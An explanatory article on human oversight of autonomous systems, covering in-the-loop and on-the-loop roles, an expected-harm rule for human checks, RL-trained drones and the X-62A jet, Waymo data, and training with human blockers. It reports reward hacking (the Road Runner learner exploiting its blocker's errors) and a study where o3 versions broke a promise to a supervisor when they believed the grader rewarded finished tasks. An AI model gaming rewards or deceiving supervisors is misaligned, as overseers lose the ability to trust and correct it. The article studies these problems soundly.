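# Keeping humans as final decision-makers in autonomous systems whose errors have serious consequences

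## What it means for a person to have the final say

A person has the final say over an autonomous system when the machine senses its surroundings and works out what to do, but the person keeps the power to decide whether a consequential action happens. Engineers and regulators discuss this arrangement for driverless vehicles, ships, drones, surgical robots and weapons.

How much it matters that a person has the final say depends on how much harm a wrong choice can do. Film recommenders and driverless cars both choose under uncertainty and will sometimes choose wrongly. If a recommender picks a bad film, the viewer loses a few minutes and switches it off, and the developer can use that signal to improve later suggestions, so few people would pay someone to approve each film. A driverless car that crosses a junction at the wrong moment can kill a pedestrian, and nothing the system learns afterwards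 can undo the death.

The demand for a human "final say" is best known from the debate over lethal autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as the main principle of meaningful human control, which requires that people's reasons and responsibility actually govern what an autonomous system does. A narrower definition is more useful for design. A person has the final say over an action if they can determine whether it happens, whatever the machine proposes.

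### How a machine learns to choose

Some autonomous systems follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, while others learn their rules. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning that deals most directly with action. An RL system tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that score well, without anyone telling it which action is right.

The *state* is the situation as the system represents it, and an *action* is something the system can do in that situation. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives location, speed and direction as typical parts of a state, and acceleration or braking as typical actions. The *reward* is the score that follows an action. The *policy* π is a rule that assigns a probability π(u | x) to each action u available in state x, and the probabilities for any one state add up to one. If a car is doing 40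 km/h with a pedestrian twenty metres ahead, its policy might be to brake with probability 0.98 and hold its speed with probability 0.02.

Training tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. This is harder than maximizing the next reward because an action's consequences are often delayed. A car that enters a bend too fast loses no reward until several seconds later.

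Someone has to choose the reward numbers, and that choice can determine how the machine behaves. Suppose a designer gives a car one point for every second it saves and takes away 1,000 points for a collision. At a certain crossing, driving through without slowing saves five seconds and causes a collision once in a thousand passes. The expected reward is 5 − (0.001 × 1,000) = 4 points, compared with zero for slowing down, so the best policy is to drive through. If the penalty is 10,000 points, the expected reward is 5 − 10 = −5, so the best policy is to slow down. The person who set the penalty made a decision about risk to pedestrians, perhaps years in advance.

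*Exploration* means trying actions whose results the system cannot yet predict well. Without it, the system would stick with the first tolerable behavior it found. A film recommender explores by occasionally making an odd suggestion, but a self-driving car on a real road could explore by braking late to find out what happens.

During *training*, rewards change the policy. *Deployment* is the use of the policy in real service, usually with learning and exploration switched off, although a developer can let a system keep learning. A human check during training has to limit the harm from mistakes that are a deliberate part of learning, while a check during deployment has to catch mistakes that remain in a policy its developers thought good enough to release. Hand-written policies can have such remaining mistakes too, so much of what follows also applies to systems built without RL.

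### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on automation commonly divide human roles into "in the loop" and "on the loop", but use the terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it from outside. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

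A simple way to tell whether a human is in the loop or on the loop is to imagine that the person has fallen asleep. The action happens anyway if the person is on the loop, but not if the person is in it. An inattentive person on the loop therefore lets the machine's errors through. An absent person in the loop leaves the machine waiting, which can also be dangerous if the machine is a car stopped in a traffic lane.

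A person on the loop who watches closely and decides not to intervene does not change that action. Baum and Laux still consider the watching valuable, because the person would have intervened if the action had been bad. If the action can't take effect until the person approves it, that person is in the loop, even if approval has become routine.

Timing matters on the loop as well. Baum and Laux separate three modes:

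- *Synchronous*: the person watches in real time and can step in before the action takes effect.
- *Asynchronous*: the person reviews logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future.
- *Anticipatory*: the person sets limits in advance, and can revise them after seeing how the system performs.

Only synchronous oversight gives a person the final say over an individual action. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of asynchronous oversight. Eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The students had already read the answers by then, and the lecturer used the tutors' collected feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference.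 The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it cannot show how common that doubt is, but it illustrates how people can do a lot of oversight work without making any decisions.

A person in the loop who must approve every action, but does so without looking, adds no safety. Faas and colleagues write that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux apply this point to EU law. The data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a perfunctory human signature might be enough to avoid the restriction. The AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves everything without checking.

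*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person and the machine exchange. It uses the idea of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can query an outside source. In trivial monitoring, the machine computes its answer without needing the person. In a single endpoint arrangement, the machine puts one question to the person, whose reply decides the outcome. In the most involved arrangement, the machine can query the person repeatedly, and each question may depend on earlier replies. In ordinary speech, "a human in the loop" can describe any of these, so a buyer or regulator learns very little about a product from the phrase alone.

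### Scales of automation

An older way to describe how people and computers divide work is a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts without regard to the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but Sheridan and Verplank had not intended it for that purpose.

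Baum and Laux point to a break in the middle of this scale, between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Level 6 is only one small step further towards automation, but a person's failure to respond now lets the action go ahead instead of preventing it.

For road vehicles, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) defines six levels of automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a user ready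 to take over when something fails. A Level 4 system handles its own failures by reaching a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, but it works only within set limits, such as a mapped city district. Level 5 removes those limits. ISO has since marked the text for revision.

These levels describe the role that the designers expect each party to play. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver, so the level number doesn't show that a person is really in control. It also doesn't establish who has the final say in a Level 4 vehicle, which may receive remote assistance (information or advice from an operator at a distance) while it continues to drive itself.

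### Three levels at which a person can decide

A person may have the final say over decisions at three levels. The narrowest is a single manoeuvre, such as braking, swerving or holding course, which must be decided within a second or so. The next is the plan for one situation, such as whether to change lanes or which way to go around a blocked road. The broadest is whether the system operates at all in a particular place, in particular weather or with a particular version of its software.

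Baum and Laux use one imaginary car to show how a person's role can vary from decision to decision. The table sorts their examples by level and adds the dispatch of a driverless vehicle, an example from ISO and SAE International.

| Decision | Level | The person's part | Does the person have the final say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Manoeuvre | May adjust sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand | No |
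| Lane change | Plan | Must confirm before the car moves over | Yes |
| Route around traffic | Plan | Can override a route that the car otherwise follows | Yes, if the person acts in time |
| Destination | Plan | Must enter or change it | Yes |
| Driverless service | Operation | Engages the ADS after checking that the vehicle is ready, and disengages it afterwards | Yes, where a person does the dispatching |

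The condition in the last row matters because ISO and SAE International also allow for software that dispatches many vehicles at once. A company can then formally have a "dispatching entity" without any person deciding whether to dispatch a particular car.

A person can have the final say at one level of decision without having it at another. A passenger who confirms a lane change has decided whether the car moves over, but if a motorcycle appears halfway through, the car's software controls the swerve. The driver of a Level 2 car can brake at any moment, and so has the final say over a manoeuvre, but cannot withdraw a faulty software version from thousands of other cars. A fleet manager may be able to withdraw that software but unable to prevent any single collision.

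*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division inside organisations. Real-time overseers halt or correct single outputs. Systemic overseers look at patterns over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned or retrained, while compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Systemic and compliance oversight are slower and affect far more actions at once, but they often rely on evidence that includes harm that has already happened. An organisation with only these two forms can therefore prevent a repeat accident more easily than a first one.

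### Why people want a person there

*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) finds three broad reasons in the literature for requiring human participation, which are moral judgment, accountability and performance. Designers often cite these reasons together, but they call for different arrangements, and a person placed to serve one may be of little use for another.

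The moral reason for giving people the final say is that they can bring empathy and a sense of context to choices that a rule cannot fully cover. In a criminal court, this is a reason to keep a judge in the loop, with time to consider the individual case. A car about to crash leaves no time for that, so people have to make the moral decision earlier, when they set the reward numbers or limits on the car's behaviour. Liu and Xu argue that society, not programmers alone, should agree on the priorities between passengers and pedestrians. This would be anticipatory human authority, which does not require a human driver.

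Accountability requires an identifiable person or organisation with real power over the outcome. McCoy and colleagues describe a gap in American law, where it is unclear who, if anyone, is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody intended or could foresee. Adding a human overseer may not fill this gap. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A vehicle operator who gets half a second's warning is easy to blame but can do almost nothing. It may be better to hold accountable the person who approved the vehicle for service, who had more time and more choice. Chiodo and colleagues add that designers face an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and keeping the AI technically explainable.

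Of the reasons to give a person the final say, better performance is the one experiments can test most directly. People may cope better than machines with cases unlike the training data, and because they make different errors from the machine, they can catch some of its mistakes. McCoy and colleagues cite an Australian government system that often overestimated the debts of people with irregular incomes, a group its designers had not considered. They also cite airliners, which fly mostly on automation while pilots monitor it, although pilots are a frequent cause of accidents and lose skills they rarely use.

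A person with the final say must be able to intervene, and their interventions must do more good than harm. Gaube and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding standards: taking over when the machine fails, spotting its errors, and relying on it selectively enough that person and machine together outperform either alone. The person's judgment must also be independent of the machine's. Baum and Laux observe that overseers who come to see a situation through the machine's representations lose some of their ability to judge it separately, and may miss what the machine missed.

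Sometimes performance is a reason to allow no human override at all. McCoy and colleagues imagine a network of automated cars crossing a junction at high speed, each relying on the others to be predictable. If any passenger could brake at will, every car would have to allow for sudden stops, and the loss of coordination could outweigh the benefit of the override even if each human decision were better than the machine's.

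In office decisions, too, one reason for keeping a human involved can hold where another fails. According to Leiden University's (2026) summary of a podcast with Fink, who wrote a commentary chapter on the AI Act's human-oversight article, people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but they can give those affected a hearing. An official who listens to appeals may therefore be worth having even if they are poor at detecting errors. A pedestrian in front of a car needs the error caught, and a hearing at that moment would not help.

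Liu and Xu propose matching human authority to risk. The machine would decide alone on routine low-risk tasks, people would supervise its proposals at moderate risk, and a person would make the decision at high risk. This is workable for a surgical plan but not for emergency braking, where the stakes are as high as they can be and people would die if the car waited for a human decision. For braking, people have to decide beforehand, either by setting the thresholds or by judging whether the car should be on the road.

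## Deciding which mistakes need a human check

A human check has drawbacks even when it works. The operator has to pay staff, the machine may have to wait, and the person will sometimes block a correct action. A check is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it adds, which depends on how often the machine makes mistakes, how much damage a mistake does, and how well the person can tell mistakes from correct actions.

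A broader argument is that, because of how reinforcement learning works, people should use it only where mistakes are minor, and should otherwise have a person review the system's decisions before they take effect. Accepting this argument would settle many cases in advance.

### The argument that RL belongs where mistakes are minor

The argument rests on four points about RL: it learns by making mistakes, its reward may leave out something important, it gets little practice with rare events, and its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict.

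The point about learning by error is weaker than it sounds, because the errors can happen in a simulator, where a crash only uses some computing time. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) says that before learning starts, people must decide whether to build a simulator, how accurate to make it, and how to carry what the system learns over to the real world. A good simulator removes most of the danger of exploration, leaving the danger that the simulator is wrong. A developer who has to train on the real machine needs some way for a person to block its actions.

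The worry about rewards is better founded. Taylor gives two examples of policies that earned high rewards by doing something nobody wanted, a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that looped to collect reward instead of completing its task. In a more serious case, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, developers trained software to fly a fighter jet in simulated dogfights, where it consistently beat human pilots. The simulations at first had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so a policy could have scored well with turns that would break a real jet. The developers added the rule before any live flight. This omission was easy to find because every aerospace engineer knows about structural limits, but omissions that nobody thinks to look for are more dangerous.

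Rare events are a problem because training data may contain few or no examples of them. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million decisions. There is about a 90% chance that a training set of 100,000 decisions doesn't include it, and even ten million decisions would include only about ten examples. Engineers can stage the same situation thousands of times in a simulator, which largely solves the problem, but only for dangers they have thought of. Human drivers seldom meet rare events either, but they can draw on what they know from outside driving.

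Unfamiliar conditions can be ordinary. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a drone whose policy was trained in simulation to intercept another aircraft. When the first real flights went badly, the researchers couldn't tell whether the policy was at fault or the vision system was losing sight of the target. They replaced the target with a virtual one, a position that existed only in software, and the interceptions worked. But every simulated engagement had ended when the drone reached its target, so the policy had no training in what to do afterwards. In three of six real engagements with a stationary virtual target, the drone flew through it and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view, which was harmless because there was nothing to hit.

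So the argument is strongest against a system that learns on real equipment, from a reward nobody has examined closely, and then works in places unlike those it trained in. Developers can change all three conditions, but they cannot eliminate the finished policy's errors, so the next decision is whether a person should check what it does.

### When a check lowers expected harm

Suppose a machine's decision is dangerously wrong with probability *p*, and such an error causes harm *L*. Without a human check, the expected harm is *p* × *L*.

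Now let a person review the decision. The person's catch rate is *h*, so the errors they miss still contribute *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. They also override a fraction *f* of the machine's correct actions, and each needless override costs *C*. Correct actions occur with probability 1 − *p*, so needless overrides add (1 − *p*)*fC*. The review itself costs *r*, whatever its result. The total with a check is therefore

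*p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fC* + *r*

This is smaller than *pL* when

***p·h·L* > (1 − *p*)·*f·C* + *r***

The left side is the harm that the person prevents, and the right side is the needless overrides and review costs that the check adds. Both sides must use the same unit, so the designer has to compare injuries with delays and wages. That comparison is a moral judgment, much like choosing the size of a collision penalty in a reinforcement learning reward.

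The table applies the rule to 10,000 decisions, with a catch rate of 70% and a needless-override rate of 5%. The figures are invented to show how the rule works.

| | Machine wrong 1% of the time | Machine wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 7 |
| Correct actions | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Needless overrides | 495 | about 500 |
| Harm needed to justify the check, before review costs | *L* more than about 7 × *C* | *L* more than about 71 × *C* |

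When the machine becomes ten times more reliable, the person has a tenth as many errors to catch but overrides just as many correct actions. An error must therefore be about ten times as harmful to justify the same check. Review costs raise the required harm further. If each review costs a hundredth of *C*, 10,000 reviews cost 100 × *C*, and the thresholds rise to about 8.5 and 86.

For a film recommender, a bad suggestion and a needlessly blocked good one do about equal harm, so the check fails by a wide margin. For a ship's change of course, an error could cause a collision, while a needless override may delay the ship a few minutes, so *L* could be many thousands of times *C* and the check passes easily. The check fails for emergency braking because cancelling a correct stop can itself cause a fatal crash, which makes *C* about as large as *L*, and because a person has so little time that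 *h* is close to zero.

An average error rate does not show which decisions most need checking. Suppose that, of the 100 errors in the first column of the table, 90 are among 1,000 difficult decisions and 10 are among the other 9,000. If the person reviews only the difficult decisions, they catch 63 errors and make about 46 needless overrides, so the check is worthwhile even if an error is slightly less harmful than a needless override. For a check of the easy decisions to be worthwhile, *L* would have to exceed about 64 × *C*. Checking selectively therefore makes sense if someone can identify the difficult decisions beforehand, but the machine's own confidence is not a sufficient guide, because a machine that is confidently wrong will not flag its worst errors.

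The rule simplifies in ways that a designer should correct for. It treats a caught error as harmless, but stopping a car in a live traffic lane can itself be dangerous. It holds *h* and *f* fixed, although both depend on the design of the check and both rise if the person intervenes at the slightest doubt. It also assumes that adding a person leaves *p* unchanged, but a company may release less reliable software because somebody is watching, and this could cause more harm than before.

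*L* depends partly on whether people can undo the error. If they can easily reverse it within an hour, *L* is the effort and expense of reversing it plus any harm done in that hour, and reading the logs afterwards may be enough. For example, a drone that delivers a parcel to the wrong garden can go back for it. A reversible error can still become permanent if nobody notices it in time, so designers need to ask how quickly someone would find out.

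*L* also grows with the number of people exposed. A wrong turn by a ferry carrying 400 passengers puts more lives at risk than the same turn by an uncrewed survey boat. Software increases exposure less visibly, because every vehicle in a fleet may run the same policy. If the policy misreads a certain road sign, a thousand cars can misread it on the same day. This favours a careful human decision before release, when one review covers all the cars and *r* is incurred only once.

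Expected harm is an average, so many small delays can outweigh a death. People who don't accept this trade-off can first set a maximum acceptable risk of death, then use the rule to choose among the arrangements that stay within it.

### What a person may know that the machine does not

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, show that a person who often makes mistakes is not necessarily a poor choice of checker, although the rule seems to suggest otherwise. Their argument is about what the person can observe, and it applies even to a machine that has finished learning.

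In one simulation, a physician regularly sees a patient, measures a hormone level and decides whether to give a drug. The patient's mood and wealth, which the physician can see, also affect how the treatment turns out. The hospital wants to automate the decision with a software agent that has an exact model of how treatment affects health, but privacy rules deny the agent any data on patients' mood or wealth. This agent does no better than choosing treatments at random, and the physician does worse than random. Another agent, which receives both the hormone level and the treatment the physician is about to choose, outperforms them all.

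A simpler invented case shows how bad advice can help. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden condition, and a drug helps only those who have it. A confused doctor can recognise the condition but always gives the drug to the patients without it. An agent that cannot see the condition is right 50% of the time on its own. If it sees what the doctor intends and does the opposite, it is right every time, because the doctor's choice reveals who has the condition.

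For a single decision, an ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected reward given what it observes. Zhang and Bareinboim's "counterfactual agent" also takes into account the action the person intends. Because it can ignore that intention, its best policy is never worse than the ordinary agent's. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that knowing the person's intention doesn't improve performance if the person's decision depends only on things the agent can also observe.

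Zhang and Bareinboim thus give a reason to keep a person involved, but not to give that person the final say. In their model, the person provides information to the agent, which makes the final choice and may do the reverse of what the person advised. Their example is also a simulation in which the agent knows precisely how the world works and the physician decides in the same way throughout. A real physician who noticed that the software kept reversing their advice might start to advise differently, and the information would be lost.

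A vehicle designer can use the result to identify cases where human advice adds nothing because the person has no observations that the vehicle lacks. A remote operator who sees only the camera images that the car has already processed is in this position. By contrast, a ship's officer who has just heard over the radio that a fishing boat has lost its steering knows something that the navigation software may be unable to detect. However, the proof compares the best possible policies, and real software falls short of them, so a person looking at the same image as the car may still recognise a police officer's gesture that the car misreads.

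### Machines that learned in simulation

Drone racing is a good test of whether reinforcement learning is suitable where mistakes are more than minor, because the drones are fast physical machines. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, a quadcopter that flies itself using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

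Swift's control policy learned in simulation, where it was rewarded for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view. A policy trained only in simulation performs poorly on a real drone because real air, motors and cameras differ from simulated ones. The researchers therefore flew the drone around the real track while an external motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They measured how the drone's movements and its own position estimates differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

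The drone, Swift, won 15 of its 25 races, beating each champion more often than it lost, and set the fastest race time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. It therefore lost about a third of all its races to collisions, a rate that is acceptable for a small drone but would be unacceptable for an aircraft with passengers. Some of this risk arose because Swift's reward took no account of its opponent. Human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead, while Swift always flew for the fastest expected time.

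Swift's vision system could also fail if the track looked different from how it had looked in training, for example under different lighting, and Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. Human pilots coped with both. But no person could have checked Swift's manoeuvres during a race, because it took about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into an action, while expert pilots took an average of 220. At 100 km/h, a drone covers about six metres in 220 milliseconds.

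A crash in a crewed fighter jet would be serious. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied the software, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents learn by reinforcement learning in simulation, fighting millions of dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents, and go through three phases of testing before they fly a real aircraft.

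Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flight tests in December 2022, in which the software fought simulated adversaries. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the dogfighting programme. Its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions no major problems but notes "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it doesn't describe.

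In 2023 the software flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in little more than a second. The safety pilots could disengage the software at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programme manager told reporters pilots had not needed to take over in the earlier flights either. He declined to say who won because the results were classified.

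There were too few flights to show that the safety pilots were unnecessary. Kohler reports 21 test flights in total, while the magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. If nobody had to intervene in 21 similar flights, the true rate at which intervention is needed could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The flights were not really similar, either, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, and any change could have introduced a new fault. Even without intervening, the pilots helped make it reasonable to try untested software in the air.

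Later flights show how hard it can be to recognise a machine's error. In 2025, software flew the X-62A after being trained to evade missiles in randomized simulations. Aerospace America does not say whether the training used RL, but reports that the crew took over once the software had dodged the simulated missile, been hit by it or exceeded safety limits. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats. A pilot who took control whenever the aircraft did something unfamiliar might have overridden a good manoeuvre, so the written safety limits were a better reason to intervene than surprise.

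Pilots have stayed in the cockpit as testing has expanded. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flying the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights in April 2026. DARPA (2026) describes standard F-16s that the Air Force has converted for the same kind of work. A pilot monitors the software and can retake control with a switch.

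These cases show that RL can be used even where mistakes are serious. The X-62A could have killed its own crew or the pilot of the other aircraft. Before trusting the RL policy with that risk, the developers added many safeguards, including structural limits, staged tests and a pilot with an independent switch. Swift flew with much less protection because its failures would do little harm.

Flight testing assumes that a policy will behave in service much as it did under test. This is reasonable for a drone controller, which has no representation of being tested, but less so for software agents built on language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents about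 which behavior earned a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work. In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More RL had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would score well. The researchers tested mainly coding tasks, and safety training might change the result. But if such a model has learned to seek a person's approval, the errors that reach that person will tend to look correct, and the person will catch a smaller share of them than a test with random errors would suggest.

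### When the machine errs less than the people

The strongest objection to human checks is that the machine may already make fewer mistakes than the people who would check it. Driverless taxis provide the most relevant evidence. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. The first figure means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, the reduction was only 48%. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

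Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and that other researchers can download, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths. The human benchmark comes from police records and includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Remote staff also give the cars information in unusual situations, so the safety record reflects some human help.

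Even with these limits, the difference is a strong reason not to put a human driver back in charge. It is weaker evidence about human checks, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, whereas a check involves a person watching a car drive itself. Someone who drives worse than the car can still catch some of its errors, just as the physician in Zhang and Bareinboim's example gave useful advice while choosing badly. The value of a check depends on how many of the car's errors the person catches and how often they interfere with correct driving.

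The second of these quickly becomes the larger problem. Suppose a person had sat in every Waymo car for all 271.3 million miles, prevented 70% of the serious crashes, and made one needless override every 10,000 miles. Both rates are invented, and the second would be a fairly good performance. The person would have prevented about two serious crashes and made about 27,000 needless overrides. If one in 13,000 of those overrides had caused a serious crash, the benefit would have disappeared. The person might also have prevented some minor crashes, but somebody would have had to pay for supervision over 271 million miles. Constant supervision is hard to justify for a machine this reliable. It could still be worth having a person decide what the car should do when the software's confidence is low, or whether the service should run during a snowstorm.

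Waymo's safety page reports crash rates without attributing them to any training method or showing how much of the driving depends on RL, so the company's record is not evidence for or against RL in particular. Taylor wrote in 2023 that there had been relatively few successful uses of RL in real-world tasks. Even a system known for RL may use it for only one part. In Swift, RL trained the control policy, while a separate neural network found the gates and conventional methods estimated the drone's position. To judge RL's role in a driving system, a buyer or regulator would have to ask which components it trained and how the other components limit them.

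If people make more errors than machines at a task, a machine can check the person. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of tests in which a human pilot flew the X-62A and software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Ordinary F-16s already carry a system that takes control if the pilot fails to avoid an imminent collision with the ground or another aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved lives. The expected-harm rule applies here too, but *p* is the pilot's error rate, and *h* and *f* describe the software. An automatic limit can also restrain another machine, so it is an alternative to a human check when an error would leave a person no time to react.

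## Training a learning system while a person can block its actions

An RL system that trains on real equipment will sometimes propose an action too dangerous to allow. A person can monitor the proposed actions, letting most through and replacing the dangerous ones. Safety drivers in test cars already did this before Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned the practice into an RL training method in *Trial without Error*. Their method trains a classifier on the person's decisions, and the classifier then takes over the blocking.

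### From a human blocker to a learned one

At each step the learner proposes an action, and the person judges whether it would be catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even at the start of training. If so, the person substitutes a safe action, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward. The person allows actions that are merely slow or clumsy. The software records each situation, proposed action and decision, and the researchers train a classifier, the "Blocker", on these records. The Blocker then permanently replaces the person, while the learner keeps improving.

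Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game does real harm, so they treated certain outcomes as catastrophic. They chose only outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which meant the person blocking actions needed no skill at the game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
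| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on Level 1 | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Two of the researchers watched the game at reduced speed for about four and a half hours. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

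Penalizing learners heavily for each catastrophe without blocking it worked much less well, and these learners never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network that keeps learning loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

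The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because the learner could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying to replay the level, but after 16 million frames the learner learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. That position was probably unlike any in the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level.

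The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few careless labels had caused errors in the Blocker that the learner found through ordinary trial and error. Blocking a learner's actions is therefore harder for a classifier than sorting a fixed set of pictures, because the reward can train the learner to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

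### How the hours grow when catastrophes are rare

The Blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and the person has to watch until the learner has attempted enough of them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time *C* as

***C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N***

where *t* is the time a person takes over one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for every attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds and *N* was 120. The first and last rows below use the researchers' own values of *ρ*, and the middle row is added for comparison.

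| Observations per attempted catastrophe | Observations to watch | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | about 20,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 11 days |
| 100,000 | 12 million | about 110 days |

Teaching a classifier that a paddle should stay out of one part of the screen would take 110 days if somebody watched around the clock, or about 330 working days in eight-hour shifts. The figure of 100,000 is realistic because the Pong learner attempted catastrophes about that rarely once it had learned to avoid them. A person would therefore have to watch for much longer to train the Blocker if the learner started out fairly safe, as it should on a public road.

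Saunders and colleagues suggest reducing *ρ* by having the learner seek out catastrophes early, possibly in a simulator. A simulator is the sensible place for this, because on a real vehicle the person would have to catch a long run of deliberate near-disasters. They also suggest calling the person only when the learner approaches an unfamiliar situation. That saves the person's time, but whatever decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger.

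### Learning from the takeover itself

Blocking an action teaches the learner to avoid it. A driver who takes the wheel also demonstrates what to do instead, often for several seconds, and later methods use that demonstration.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses human intervention in imitation learning, where a policy copies a person's actions and needs no reward. A policy trained only on good driving has few examples of recovering from bad positions, so one small error can lead to larger ones. An earlier method, DAgger, addressed this by letting the learner make mistakes while an expert supplied the right actions, but control could switch between them at every step. The controls then seemed to lag, which could degrade the steering the learner was supposed to copy from the expert. In HG-DAgger, the person takes control on seeing danger, keeps it until the car is safe,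 and then hands it back. Only these recoveries are added to the training data.

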